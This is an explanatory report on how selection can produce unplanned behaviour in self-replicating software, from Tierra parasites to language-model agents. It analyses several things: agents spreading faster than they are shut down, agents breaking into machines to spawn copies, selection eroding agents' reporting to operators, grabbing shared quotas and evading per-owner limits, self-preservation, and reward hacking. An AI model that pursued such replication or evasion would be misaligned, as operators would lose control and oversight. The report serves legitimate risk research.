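# Unplanned adaptations in self-replicating software agents

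## What is a self-replicating software agent, and what counts as an adaptation nobody designed?

A self-replicating software agent is a program that acts on its surroundings and causes working copies of itself to run. Examples include computer worms, which spread from machine to machine across a network, and digital organisms, the small self-copying programs that researchers keep in simulated worlds such as Tierra and Avida to study evolution. The newest kind is the language-model agent, which is built around a large language model (an AI system that produces text) and can run commands, call online services and start more instances of itself. The best-known attempt to make such agents replicate is Spore.fun, a project in which they had to earn money and breed on the open internet.

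Copying alone doesn't change how the programs behave. But if the copies differ, and some variants last longer or copy themselves more than others, the make-up of the population shifts. This shift is called selection, and it can lead programs to behave in ways their authors neither wrote nor wanted. An emergent adaptation is an inherited trait that no designer specified and that spreads because it helps its carriers survive or copy themselves.

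A self-replicating agent can rely on outside help to copy itself. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no known organism builds itself unaided: a virus uses a cell's entire machinery, and humans need a mate and a supply of amino acids. Likewise, a worm needs an operating system, and a language-model agent needs electricity, a server and usually another company's model. A program counts as self-replicating if it starts the copying and the copy can do the same. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use this criterion to distinguish reproduction from scaling. An agent has reproduced when each new instance runs independently and can earn, adapt and reproduce in turn, whereas a firm that starts a hundred more instances of its chatbot has only scaled it. A language model without tools cannot reproduce this way because it only outputs text, so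 *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, treats tools as a practical requirement.

### What a copy inherits

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general scheme for machine self-reproduction in the mid-twentieth century. A machine that reproduces needs a description of itself, which it uses both as instructions for building the offspring and as data to copy into it. In a digital organism, one string of instructions serves both purposes. When the organism runs the string, it writes a duplicate elsewhere in memory, and if the duplicate contains an error, its descendants inherit the altered instruction. A worm also carries its own code, but ordinary computers copy files exactly, so its offspring are normally identical unless the author programmed in variation or somebody edits the file.

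A language-model agent has several parts. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system for improving such agents, lists the model with its weights (the numbers set by training), a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before its task), the code that routes the model's requests to its tools, and the code that extracts an answer. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. This report treats the prompt separately, although *SIA* counts it as part of the scaffold, because the prompt can vary between agents that run the same code. Long-running agents also build up a memory of notes, files and records as they work. In Qu and colleagues' account, a replicating agent passes its code, configuration, keys, policies and memory to the new instance.

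| Part of the replicator | What the copy receives | Where heritable variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital organism: instructions | The whole string | Copying errors built into the simulated world |
| Worm: code | The program file | Edits by people, or variation that the author programmed in |
| Language-model agent: weights | An exact file, or access to the same hosted model | Normally nowhere |
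| Language-model agent: scaffold | Code and configuration | Edits by developers or by the agent |
| Language-model agent: system prompt | A text | Rewriting by a person or a model |
| Language-model agent: memory | Notes, records, learned routines | Whatever the agent has stored since it started |

The row on weights is the surprising one, since most people imagine an AI system copying itself by copying its weights. Copying a weight file is easy and exact, and Hintze concludes that a model that replicates this way does not evolve, because its offspring do not differ. Many agents never handle weights. They call a hosted model over the internet, and their copies inherit only the means of calling it.

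There are several ways to make weights vary, but each has a drawback. A model can output a text that trains its successor from scratch, so that errors in the text act as mutations. Hintze did this, but with networks of at most about 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a commercial model. A parent can also teach a child from samples of its own output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. After two days on a rented data-centre chip, the child's margin over chance on standard tests was about a third of its parent's. Researchers can also mutate the weights directly. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, an outside program merges the weights of parent models and adds small random changes, so the models do not reproduce themselves.

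In present language-model agents, most of the heritable variation lies in prompts, memory and scaffold, but safety testing tends to examine the model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that an assessment should also look at the agentic system around the model. The location of the variation supports their argument, since one deployment may be able to evolve while another with the same weights cannot.

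Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator passes on its structure. An interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes it, meets the environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some replicators are copied more than others. In a population of agents that differ only in their prompts, the prompt is the replicator and the complete running agent is the interactor, because it is the whole agent that makes a sale or goes bankrupt.

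### The conditions for selection

The usual test for whether a population can evolve comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- Variation: individuals in the population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment.
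- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through genes, culture, or a text file that one agent gives another. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Limited money or computing power makes selection among software agents stronger, but plentiful resources would not end it.

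Digital organisms meet all three conditions of variation, heredity and selection, because their makers built the worlds they run in for that purpose. A worm that makes perfect copies lacks variation, however fast it spreads. So does an agent that starts a thousand instances with the same weights, code and prompt and an empty memory. If each instance passes its accumulated notes to its offspring, the population has both variation and heredity. Selection then depends on whether the notes affect survival or copying.

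Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately met the conditions with a simple setup in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for simulated money over 25 rounds. They all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one. To create the new agent's prompt, they had the model rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation".

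The three principles are a good guide but not a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, including populations that satisfy the principles yet stay at an equilibrium. In another, two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but one breeds twice as fast. The faster variant will take over, even though a simple count of offspring shows no difference between them. Because software can copy itself in seconds, it is safer to define its fitness as the rate at which a variant leaves surviving copies in a given environment, whether or not it is useful to anyone.

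Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that unequal reproduction alone does not establish whether a trait caused the inequality or merely accompanied it. If a data centre burns down and most of the surviving agents happen to be polite, politeness has become common without having helped any of them survive.

### Adaptation, by-product and drift

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its carriers. In one of Hintze's experiments, each organism was a tiny language model that wrote a program for copying its own weights. The program included a line, originally written by Hintze, that altered a few of those weights at random. In twelve populations, two stray characters turned most of that line into a comment, which a computer skips, so the copies stopped mutating. The carriers took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations.

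A by-product spreads because it is linked to something else that selection acts on. One of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets charged agents for every token (a short chunk of text) they produced and imposed no fine for wrong answers. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The payment rule did not reward wrong answers, but this model gets long multiplications right mainly by writing out the steps. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents in the study. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other.

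Drift is change by chance. Another of Hintze's lineages carried 100 lines of trivia that had no effect on its fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of those lines had mutated, including one that read "Sporo played at Wimbledon? tennis".

These categories can be hard to separate in practice. Hintze also gave a lineage a short story to carry, and reports the story's decay as drift. The misspellings do look like drift, but two deletions cut the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and reduced the cost of every later copy. Because the lineage's fitness depended partly on cost, those deletions may well have been adaptations.

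The copying process can also push variants in one direction without selection, which is called mutation bias. For instance, a language model asked to rewrite a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral control that kept copying and variation but chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough that a rise in accuracy in one of the markets would, on its own, have been weak evidence of selection.

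### What the author wrote and what the author wanted

Design intent is what the designers wanted an agent to do, and it can differ from what they wrote. In an early version of one of his evolving populations, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little computation they used to replicate. One mutant had destroyed its own settings and barely trained its successor, so it used extremely little computation. It took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct by generation 18. The rule worked as written, but Hintze lists the result among the outcomes he did not anticipate.

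"Unplanned" can therefore mean either that nobody wanted a behavior or that nobody wrote it. If a developer writes a loop that restarts an agent whenever it stops, and the agent keeps running long after its job is done, the result is unwanted, but it is a bug rather than an adaptation because a person wrote the code that causes it. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a second market that fined agents for wrong answers, and its population reached 94% accuracy with prompts that no person had written. That is an emergent adaptation, even though any operator would want it.

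### Four sources of unintended behaviour

When agents do something unexpected and useful to themselves, selection is only one of four possible explanations. In a hypothetical case, a population of posting agents has settled at a pace just under a platform's rate limit, which is the cap on how many requests or posts an account may make in a given period.

The agents began with different prompts, some of which led to faster posting. The platform suspended the fast accounts, while the slower agents remained and passed on their prompts. This selection among variants could happen even if no agent had any information about a cap.

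**The model's reasoning during a run** can explain why an agent works at a safe pace. The agent may have worked out the pace from an error message or the platform's documentation, which a single agent with no ancestors could do on its first day. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their study. Their agents had no basis for working out a strategy because they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory.

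**Dispositions left by training.** The model's training text presumably contained a lot of code that waits and retries after an error, so the model had this habit from the start, and so does every copy. This kind of explanation matters most for self-preservation. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, argues that the reported cases are better explained as imitation of human self-preservation in the training data than as a drive that the models acquired through strategic reasoning. This reading is contested, but it doesn't require any selection among agents.

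**Later changes by developers.** An engineer saw the suspensions and added a delay to the scaffold overnight, so to an outside observer the whole population appears to have learned something.

The four can combine, and with language models they often will. An agent may reason its way to a better prompt, save it and pass it to its copies, which then outlast their rivals, so that selection spreads a variant that reasoning produced. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, stresses this difference from biology when it presents its researchers' work on evolvable AI. Such systems could inherit traits that their parents acquired, without waiting for a lucky mutation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the possibilities separately. In its Darwinian case, inherited behaviour is fixed and only selection changes the population. In the Lamarckian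 case, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In the agent-directed case, they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Adaptation gets faster from each case to the next if learning is effective enough. Speed is therefore evidence of how a behaviour arose, because a trait that appears across a population within hours is more likely to have come from reasoning or a software update than from the slow replacement of one variant by another.

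### How this differs from specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a system meets a stated objective without achieving its intended result. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Specification gaming requires a stated objective and a system that is trying, or has learned, to meet it, whereas an emergent adaptation requires only that some variants leave more copies than others.

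Pilgrim and colleagues make this argument about their own token market. They concede that the collapse in accuracy looks like reward hacking, but say that they gave the agents no reward function to exploit and that the change arose in the population rather than in any one agent. This is right about the agents but less convincing about the market's designer, who wrote a payment rule. An operator who wanted correct answers but put a price only on tokens would have made the same mistake that causes most specification gaming.

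Specification gaming and selection can therefore overlap. Specification gaming describes how a result relates to a stated goal, and selection is one process that can produce the result. Hintze's sterile mutant, which uses few resources, is an example of both. Lo and Zhao analyse the overlap mathematically. When agents judge their own variants against a wrongly specified target, trying more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly. On the open internet there may be no stated target, in which case an agent that lasts because it uses few resources and attracts no attention is not gaming a specification.

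### Persistence and productivity

Persistence means continuing to run, or leaving copies that do. A lineage can persist even when no single instance lasts long. Qu and colleagues write the condition for this as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new working instances appear faster than existing ones are shut down. Productivity means doing the work the agent was deployed to do.

An agent can survive for many rounds without solving problems correctly. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, every agent began with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit per token. An agent that used 309 tokens a round, the first-round average, lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. One that used 160, the final-round average, could keep going for 16 rounds while getting nearly every problem wrong.

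## How does selection produce a strategy that no one wrote, and when does it favour lasting over working?

An agent that gets nearly every problem wrong can last for many rounds, but its variant becomes common only if it grows faster than the others. An invented example with two variants can show how a useless population replaces a useful one by growing faster.

### A worker and a copier

Suppose every agent receives the same amount of computing time at each step, enough to make one working copy of itself. A worker is written to spend half that time on its task and half on copying, so 100 workers become 150 in one step. Then a copying error drops the line about the task from one agent's prompt. The resulting copier spends all its time on copying, so its lineage doubles at each step, even though no one wrote its strategy.

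If the population starts with 1 copier among 1,000 agents, after t steps there are 2^t copiers and 999 × 1.5^t workers. The odds (copiers divided by workers) grow by a factor of 2/1.5 = 4/3 at each step. They reach one to one when (4/3)^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln(4/3), or about 24 steps. The table shows a population that an operator keeps at 1,000 by deleting agents at random, which leaves the odds unchanged on average.

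| Step | Copiers' share of the population | Full budgets spent on the task in that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 491 |
| 20 | 24% | 380 |
| 24 | 50% | 250 |
| 30 | 85% | 76 |
| 40 | 99% | 5 |

An operator who watched only the output would see it fall by less than 2% over the first ten steps, and might dismiss that as noise. Twenty steps later, most of the output is gone. The copiers catch up just as fast if nobody deletes anything. After 24 steps there are about 16.8 million of each variant, and the number of workers has grown at every step even though their share has fallen.

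If work brings in resources that the worker can use for copying, the worker's growth per step becomes 1.5 + 0.5r, where r is the growth produced by a full budget of work. The copier still doubles, so the worker outgrows it only if r exceeds 1. At r = 0.5, the worker grows 1.75-fold and the copier still reaches half the population, but in about 52 steps instead of 24. At r = 1.2, the worker grows 2.1-fold and the copier's share of the population shrinks.

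An agent that spends a share w of its budget on work, and the rest on copying, grows by a factor of 2 + w(r − 1). It therefore spreads faster by working less when r is below 1, and by working more when r is above 1. Real work probably has diminishing returns, with the first hour yielding more than the tenth. In that case selection settles on the amount of work at which a little more work would add as much growth as a little more copying.

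So productivity survives where it pays for copying. The quantity r has no fixed relation to the work's value to the person who receives it. If an agent's owner keeps all its earnings instead of spending them on more copies of that agent, r is zero however good the agent is. Worthless work has a high r if customers pay without checking it, as in the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, which paid for any answer.

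### When lasting beats working

An agent can also spend its budget on staying alive, for instance by keeping backups, paying for its server in advance or avoiding anything that might lead a platform to suspend its account. To include this, suppose that an agent normally survives a step with probability 0.6, and that half a budget of upkeep raises this to 0.9. Suppose also that a new copy finds a working server and account with probability e. A keeper, which spends half its budget on upkeep and half on copying, now competes with the other two variants. Their growth factors per step are:

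- Worker: 0.6 + 0.5e + 0.5r
- Copier: 0.6 + e
- Keeper: 0.9 + 0.5e

If every copy succeeds, copiers grow 1.6-fold per step and keepers grow 1.4-fold. If only one copy in five succeeds, keepers hold steady, while copiers shrink by 20% per step and workers who get no return on their work shrink by 30%. Keepers outgrow copiers once e falls below 0.6. They outgrow workers whenever r is below 0.6, because half a budget spent on upkeep saves 0.3 of an agent per step, and half a budget spent on work then adds less than that.

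Selection favours lasting over working when spending budget on survival prevents more losses than spending it on work would add in growth. It favours lasting over copying when new copies seldom become established.

Biologists reached the second condition through a puzzle about plants and animals that breed more than once. The ecologist Lamont Cole calculated that an organism that breeds once and dies needs only one extra offspring, to replace itself, to match an organism that survives to breed again. One more seed seems easy to produce, so it was unclear why so many species survive to breed again. *The continuum between semelparity and iteroparity* explains that they do so because young organisms often fail to establish themselves. Course notes from Brown University give the algebra, which comes from Charnov and Schaffer. If an annual plant makes Ba seeds, a perennial makes Bp, a seedling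 survives with probability S1 and an adult with probability S2, then the annual leaves Ba × S1 plants and the perennial leaves Bp × S1 + S2. The annual leaves more plants only if Ba − Bp is greater than S2/S1.

The same ratio applies to agents. If 90% of established agents survive a step but only 10% of new copies do, S2/S1 is 9, and an agent that shuts down after copying must make more than nine additional copies to outcompete one that keeps running. Anything that makes it harder to start a new agent, such as identity checks on new accounts, therefore raises the value of keeping an old one running.

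Survival also protects against periods when reproduction fails. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* describes a model by Murphy in which conditions fluctuate and all the young die in some years. A population whose members breed once and die is likely to go extinct in such a year, whereas long-lived adults remain and can breed again. For software agents, the equivalent of a bad year might be a month in which a platform accepts no new accounts.

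Delay also puts the worker at a disadvantage. The Brown notes compare two genotypes with the same survival chances and the same sequence of offspring numbers, except that one starts breeding a year later. Its expected lifetime offspring drop from 3.1 to 1.6, because fewer individuals live long enough to produce them. An agent that finishes its task before copying itself runs the same risk if someone might shut it down in the meantime.

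A recent model of AI agents also treats losses and additions as interchangeable. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider misaligned agents that break into computers or obtain credentials in order to run more agents. When each agent makes its own attempts, the population grows according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here N is the number of agents, τ is the average length of an attempt, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during each attempt. Losses include agents that exhaust their computing budget, lose access or get caught. With invented values of κ = 2, q = 0.1 and μ = 0.15, the population grows by 0.05 per agent in each interval of length τ. Either raising q to 0.15 or cutting μ to 0.05 would increase that growth to 0.15.

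Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agent types fixed, so their model has no selection. But if the equation is applied to two variants separately, the one with the larger κq − μ takes over. Useful work affects the outcome only if it changes one of those quantities. Lasting longer can help only up to a point, because losses cannot fall below zero. Once hardly any agents die, a variant can gain further ground only by copying more.

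### How a trait moves when selection does not act on it

The copier's task line disappeared because the task used budget that could have gone into copies. A trait that has no effect on survival or copying can also change if it is correlated with one that does. Plant and animal breeders worked out how to predict the size of such changes.

*Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) sets out the equation R = h²S, which predicts how a single trait responds to selection. S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the whole population and the average of those that reproduce. The heritability, h², is the proportion of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose a platform suspends some agents, and the survivors average 10 fewer posts an hour than the population did before. If h² is 0.4, the next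 generation will average 4 fewer posts an hour than the original population. If the agents' posting rates differed only because a language model picks its words partly at random, h² is zero and the next generation will post as often as the original population did. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) begins by drawing this distinction between selection and the evolutionary response to it.

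For several traits at once, the multivariate breeder's equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the changes in the trait averages over one generation. The matrix G has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances, which measure how far two traits are inherited together, elsewhere. β lists the selection gradients, which are the effects of each trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held constant. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) credit the equation to Lande (1979). Lande and Arnold later contributed a way to estimate the gradients from field data by multiple regression.

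With two traits the equation becomes:

- Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
- Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Let z₁ be the effort an agent puts into copying itself and z₂ how often it reports to its operator, both in standard deviations. Prompts that tell an agent to keep going without interruption tend to raise z₁ and lower z₂, so the covariance between them is negative. Take G₁₁ = 0.5, G₂₂ = 0.4 and G₁₂ = −0.3, and let selection act only on copying effort, with β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0. Copying effort then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 standard deviations per generation. Reporting falls by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, even though it has no effect on survival or copying among agents that put equal effort into copying.

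Rewarding the trait may not be enough to stop its decline. Suppose the operator notices the decline and protects agents that report, so that β₂ becomes 0.2. Reporting then changes by −0.12 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.04 per generation, so it still declines, but more slowly. It would increase only if β₂ were above 0.3.

Something similar happened to stink bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. Holsinger (2017) works through the figures in *Selection on multiple characters*. Survivors had a slightly smaller thorax on average than the dead, even though the direct effect of a larger thorax on survival was strongly positive, at +0.58 in standard units. Bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings (the correlation was 0.71), and the direct effect of longer wings was −0.74. The wings therefore contributed about −0.53 to the thorax's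 total, which left about +0.05, and the other two body measurements more than cancelled that.

Holsinger also describes Arnold's study of garter snakes in California, which estimated inheritance as well as selection. Inland snakes had about ten more tail vertebrae than coastal ones, and according to the equation, 49% of that difference was a by-product of selection on the number of body vertebrae. The calculation assumes that G stayed constant and that selection rather than drift made the populations diverge, and Holsinger warns that either assumption could be wrong.

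In a population of language-model agents, much of G comes from the model. Pilgrim and colleagues found that accuracy and token use were about as closely correlated in their neutral control as in their two markets, so the market rules did not create the correlation. Replacing the model may therefore change which behaviours are correlated, in which case old estimates of G would no longer apply.

The gradients come from correlations, so they can also make a trait that merely accompanied success look like one that caused it. Svensson discusses the widowbird, a species in which long-tailed males might attract more mates simply because healthy males grow longer tails. Malte Andersson tested this by cutting and gluing tails, and found that longer ones did increase mating success. This kind of experiment is much easier with software agents, because a researcher can change one line of a prompt and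 run the agent again.

### A hypothetical rate limit

In an invented example, ten agents with the same owner share a quota of 100 requests an hour, and each needs 10 to do its job. A changed line in one agent's prompt leads it to claim 30 at the start of every hour. The other nine divide the remaining 70 and get about 7.8 each, over a fifth less than they need. The agent that claimed 30 uses only 10 and leaves 20 idle, so the group now uses 80 requests an hour instead of 100.

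Claiming spreads if the unused quota helps the claimer survive, for example by letting it retry after errors that would otherwise end its run. The claimer also gains if the owner deletes agents that miss their targets, because its neighbours now miss theirs. But if the owner charges each agent for every request it claims, the claimer pays for the 20 it doesn't use and may itself go bankrupt.

If claiming does spread, the shortage gets worse before it levels out. Two claimers leave 5 requests for each of the other eight, and three leave about 1.4 for each of the other seven. When all ten claim 30, they average 10 again and have no dependable reserve. An agent that claims 40, or claims a second earlier, would then do better than the rest.

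The result was the opposite in the earlier hypothetical, where a platform suspended fast accounts and slower agents survived. The claim that agents "adapt to rate limits" therefore means little unless it specifies what happens at the limit and who shares it.

A cap per account gives each account its own 10 requests, so an agent can't take any from its neighbours. It can do better only by getting more out of each request or by opening more accounts. If opening an account uses fewer resources than 10 more requests provide, variants that open accounts will spread. A cap per owner removes that advantage, because all of an owner's accounts share the same 100 requests. Within the owner's fleet, however, it selects for agents that take a larger share. If the platform is bad at recognising which accounts belong together, it also selects for agents that can appear to belong to someone else.

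Microbes also evolve differently when resources are shared than when they are private. According to *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, well-mixed, nutrient-rich environments favour fast-growing cells, whereas isolated niches with limited resources favour cells that produce the most offspring from each unit of food. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* describes a test with two strains of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*. The faster strain gains 2 units of usable energy from each unit of glucose, and the slower one gains 3. When researchers enclosed the cells in droplets, each with its own supply of nutrients, the slower, more efficient strain became more common. A private cap could likewise favour agents that waste fewer requests, but they would be efficient at surviving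 and copying, which may have little to do with the task.

### Where the argument breaks down

The worker and copier model contains no chance events, but in a small population chance can outweigh selection. The usual measure is the fixation probability, which *Non-genetic variability* (2020) describes as the chance that a mutant eventually dominates the population. In the Moran process, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and another dies at each event, a single mutant that reproduces ρ times as fast as the N − 1 others takes over with probability (1 − 1/ρ) / (1 − 1/ρ^N). For ρ = 4/3 in a population of 1,000, that is 25%, so a copier with this large an advantage still disappears three times out of four. If the same error keeps occurring, though, one copier will eventually take over.

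A small reproductive advantage makes little difference in a small population. A mutant that reproduces 1% faster has about a 1% chance of taking over a population of 1,000 agents, ten times the chance of a mutant with no advantage. Among 10 agents, its chance is 10.5%, compared with 10% without the advantage, so whatever spreads there does so mostly by luck. Drift is also quick in groups of this size. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages remained after 25 rounds.

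A strategy that depends on cooperation is also at a disadvantage when it is rare. In Crawley and Tanaka's version with collaboration, the chance of success rises with the number of agents, and a population below a critical size declines even though a larger population of identical agents would grow.

Copying errors set another limit. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines a variant's replacement rate as its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that keep its defining trait. The variant with the higher replacement rate prevails. If workers always keep their trait and copiers lose theirs with probability μ, the copiers' rate is 2(1 − μ) and the workers' is 1.5. When more than a quarter of the copiers' offspring lose the trait, the copiers' rate falls below 1.5 and the population cannot maintain the trait, even though copiers grow faster.

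That calculation assumes that every agent present after a step is exposed to error. But a software agent can keep running unchanged, so that only its new copy risks losing the trait. The copier's rate is then 2 − μ, and the threshold rises to a half. Lasting therefore has a second benefit, because an agent that stays alive keeps its instructions without having to copy them.

Bull and colleagues explain that frequent copying errors shift the advantage to variants that reproduce more slowly but whose traits survive copying. If a language model rewrites the prompt for each new agent, a blunt instruction may persist where a subtle one gets lost. A larger population does little to preserve a trait, because the error threshold depends only weakly on population size, according to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*. It matters more whether errors can also restore the trait.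 If they can, Bull and colleagues show, the trait never disappears completely.

The environment can also change before any lineage has had time to take over. McEnany and Good (2026) explain in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* that a variant's success then depends on its geometric mean fitness, the average appropriate to quantities that multiply. This puts workers with irregular rewards at a disadvantage. If the reward r alternates between 0 and 2, its average is 1, the value at which worker and copier tie. But the worker grows 1.5-fold and then 2.5-fold, a factor of 3.75 over two steps, while the copier grows by a factor of 4 and wins.

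When conditions change slowly, the outcome depends on which conditions come first. If r stays at 0 for 50 steps, fewer than one agent in 1,000 is still a worker at the end, and there may be none left to benefit when work is rewarded again.

Prediction is difficult between these extremes. *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment* (Cvijovic, Good and colleagues, 2015) found that fluctuations can prevent selection from favouring mutations that are substantially beneficial on average over those that are substantially harmful. McEnany and Good simulated large populations in which many mutations compete at once. Mutations that helped in one environment and hurt in the other were sometimes 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as mutations with the same average benefit that helped equally in both. A lineage that expands during a favourable spell produces more new mutations, and some of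 those help it survive the bad spell that follows.

Populations can also evolve to adapt faster when their environment changes. In experiments with Avida's digital organisms, *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* reports that populations from a cyclic environment that switched at an intermediate rate later adapted faster than populations from environments that switched more slowly or more quickly. This advantage evolved only at the intermediate rate, but the populations kept it when the experimenters changed the rate.

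## What did the first self-copying programs evolve?

Around 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a short program that copied itself, put it in a simulated computer called Tierra and let errors build up in the copies. The program had no task, and Tierra offered no reward for doing one, so a variant could spread only by copying faster or lasting longer. It could do either in ways that harmed its neighbours.

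In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gives two reasons for not using a real computer. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to remove because they kept changing. Real machine code also breaks under almost any random change. He therefore designed a small language of 32 instructions that tolerates errors much better.

### The rules of Tierra

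In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes a shared memory, which he calls the soup, that holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own block of memory and to one more block that it claims for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code.

Processor time is the equivalent of energy. The system gives each program a small slice of time in turn. If all slices are equal, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could also make the slice grow with a program's length, which cancels or reverses that advantage.

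When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program that makes errors moves up, so the reaper tends to remove faulty programs early and the rest mostly because of age.

Variation comes from random bit flips. About one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits throughout the soup flip at a lower background rate. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

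Most machine code jumps to a numbered address, which is easily wrong after a mutation. A jump in Tierra's language instead gives a short pattern, and the system searches outward for the nearest matching label. If the program doesn't contain that label, the search can end inside a neighbouring program.

Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor by hand to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. It found the labels at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, allocated a block of memory of that size and called its copying routine. It executed 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one.

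### How a parasite copies itself

The ancestor marks its copying routine with the label 1100 and its end with the label 1110. Flipping the third bit turns 1100 into 1110. A mutant with this error finds an "end" in the middle of its own code, calculates its length as 45 and produces an offspring with only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine.

This offspring, a parasite, can still measure itself and claim memory for a copy. It then calls the label 1100, which its own code lacks. If an ancestor lies within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the system finds the label there, and the parasite's processor starts running this host's copying routine. The routine copies whatever the processor's registers (its small stores for numbers in use) point to. They still hold the parasite's address and length, so it copies the parasite.

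This bit flip was likely to happen by chance. The ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each, so at Ray's error rates about one copy in 5,000 to 12,500 should contain this exact flip. Each copy takes 813 executed instructions, so the flip should occur about once every 4 to 10 million instructions, or more often when background flips are included. Ray reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions.

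He also tested the parasite separately and found that it could reproduce with the ancestor but not alone. The host loses no processor time to the parasite and suffers only because the parasite, being shorter, competes better for memory. When parasites crowd out the hosts, fewer parasites can reach a copying routine. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper removes them and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

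### Resistance, theft and cheating

Other strategies followed within about a billion executed instructions.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | With a neighbour's routine, including the resistant host's |
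| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine and the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Only beside a similar program |
| Cheat | 27 | By catching jumps between social programs |

The second parasite descended directly from the first, with seven new instructions replacing one old one. The host's resistance was evidently hard to overcome. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length on the resistant host, and none could invade.

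The hyper-parasite exploits parasites that call its copying routine. Instead of returning control to the program that called it, the routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop. This loop measures the hyper-parasite again and puts its address and length in the registers, so the parasite's processor makes hyper-parasites from then on.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Social programs then took over. A social program jumps to a label at the end of the neighbour in front of it, and execution continues from there into the social program's own start. Using a neighbour's label allows a program to be shorter, but it fails without a similar program next to it. Cheating programs sat between two social programs, intercepted the jump and loaded their own address and length into the processor.

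"I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger. These strategies are emergent adaptations by the definition used in this report, but they depend on a rule Ray wrote that allowed programs to run each other's code. Without that rule, the 45-instruction program could not have reproduced.

### Shorter copiers and a padded one

When every program got equal time slices, the programs that did their own copying also shrank. The shortest had 22 instructions and did nothing but copy itself. It made its first copy in 146 steps instead of 839, 5.75 times as fast.

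In a different environment, Ray set each program's time slice equal to the size of the memory block it held, so that length would neither help nor hurt a program. After 15 billion instructions had run, he found a program that had only 36 instructions but claimed a block with room for 72. An instruction that doubles a number had ended up just before the one that claims memory. Half the block was therefore empty, and the program received twice the processor time that a block of 36 would have given it.

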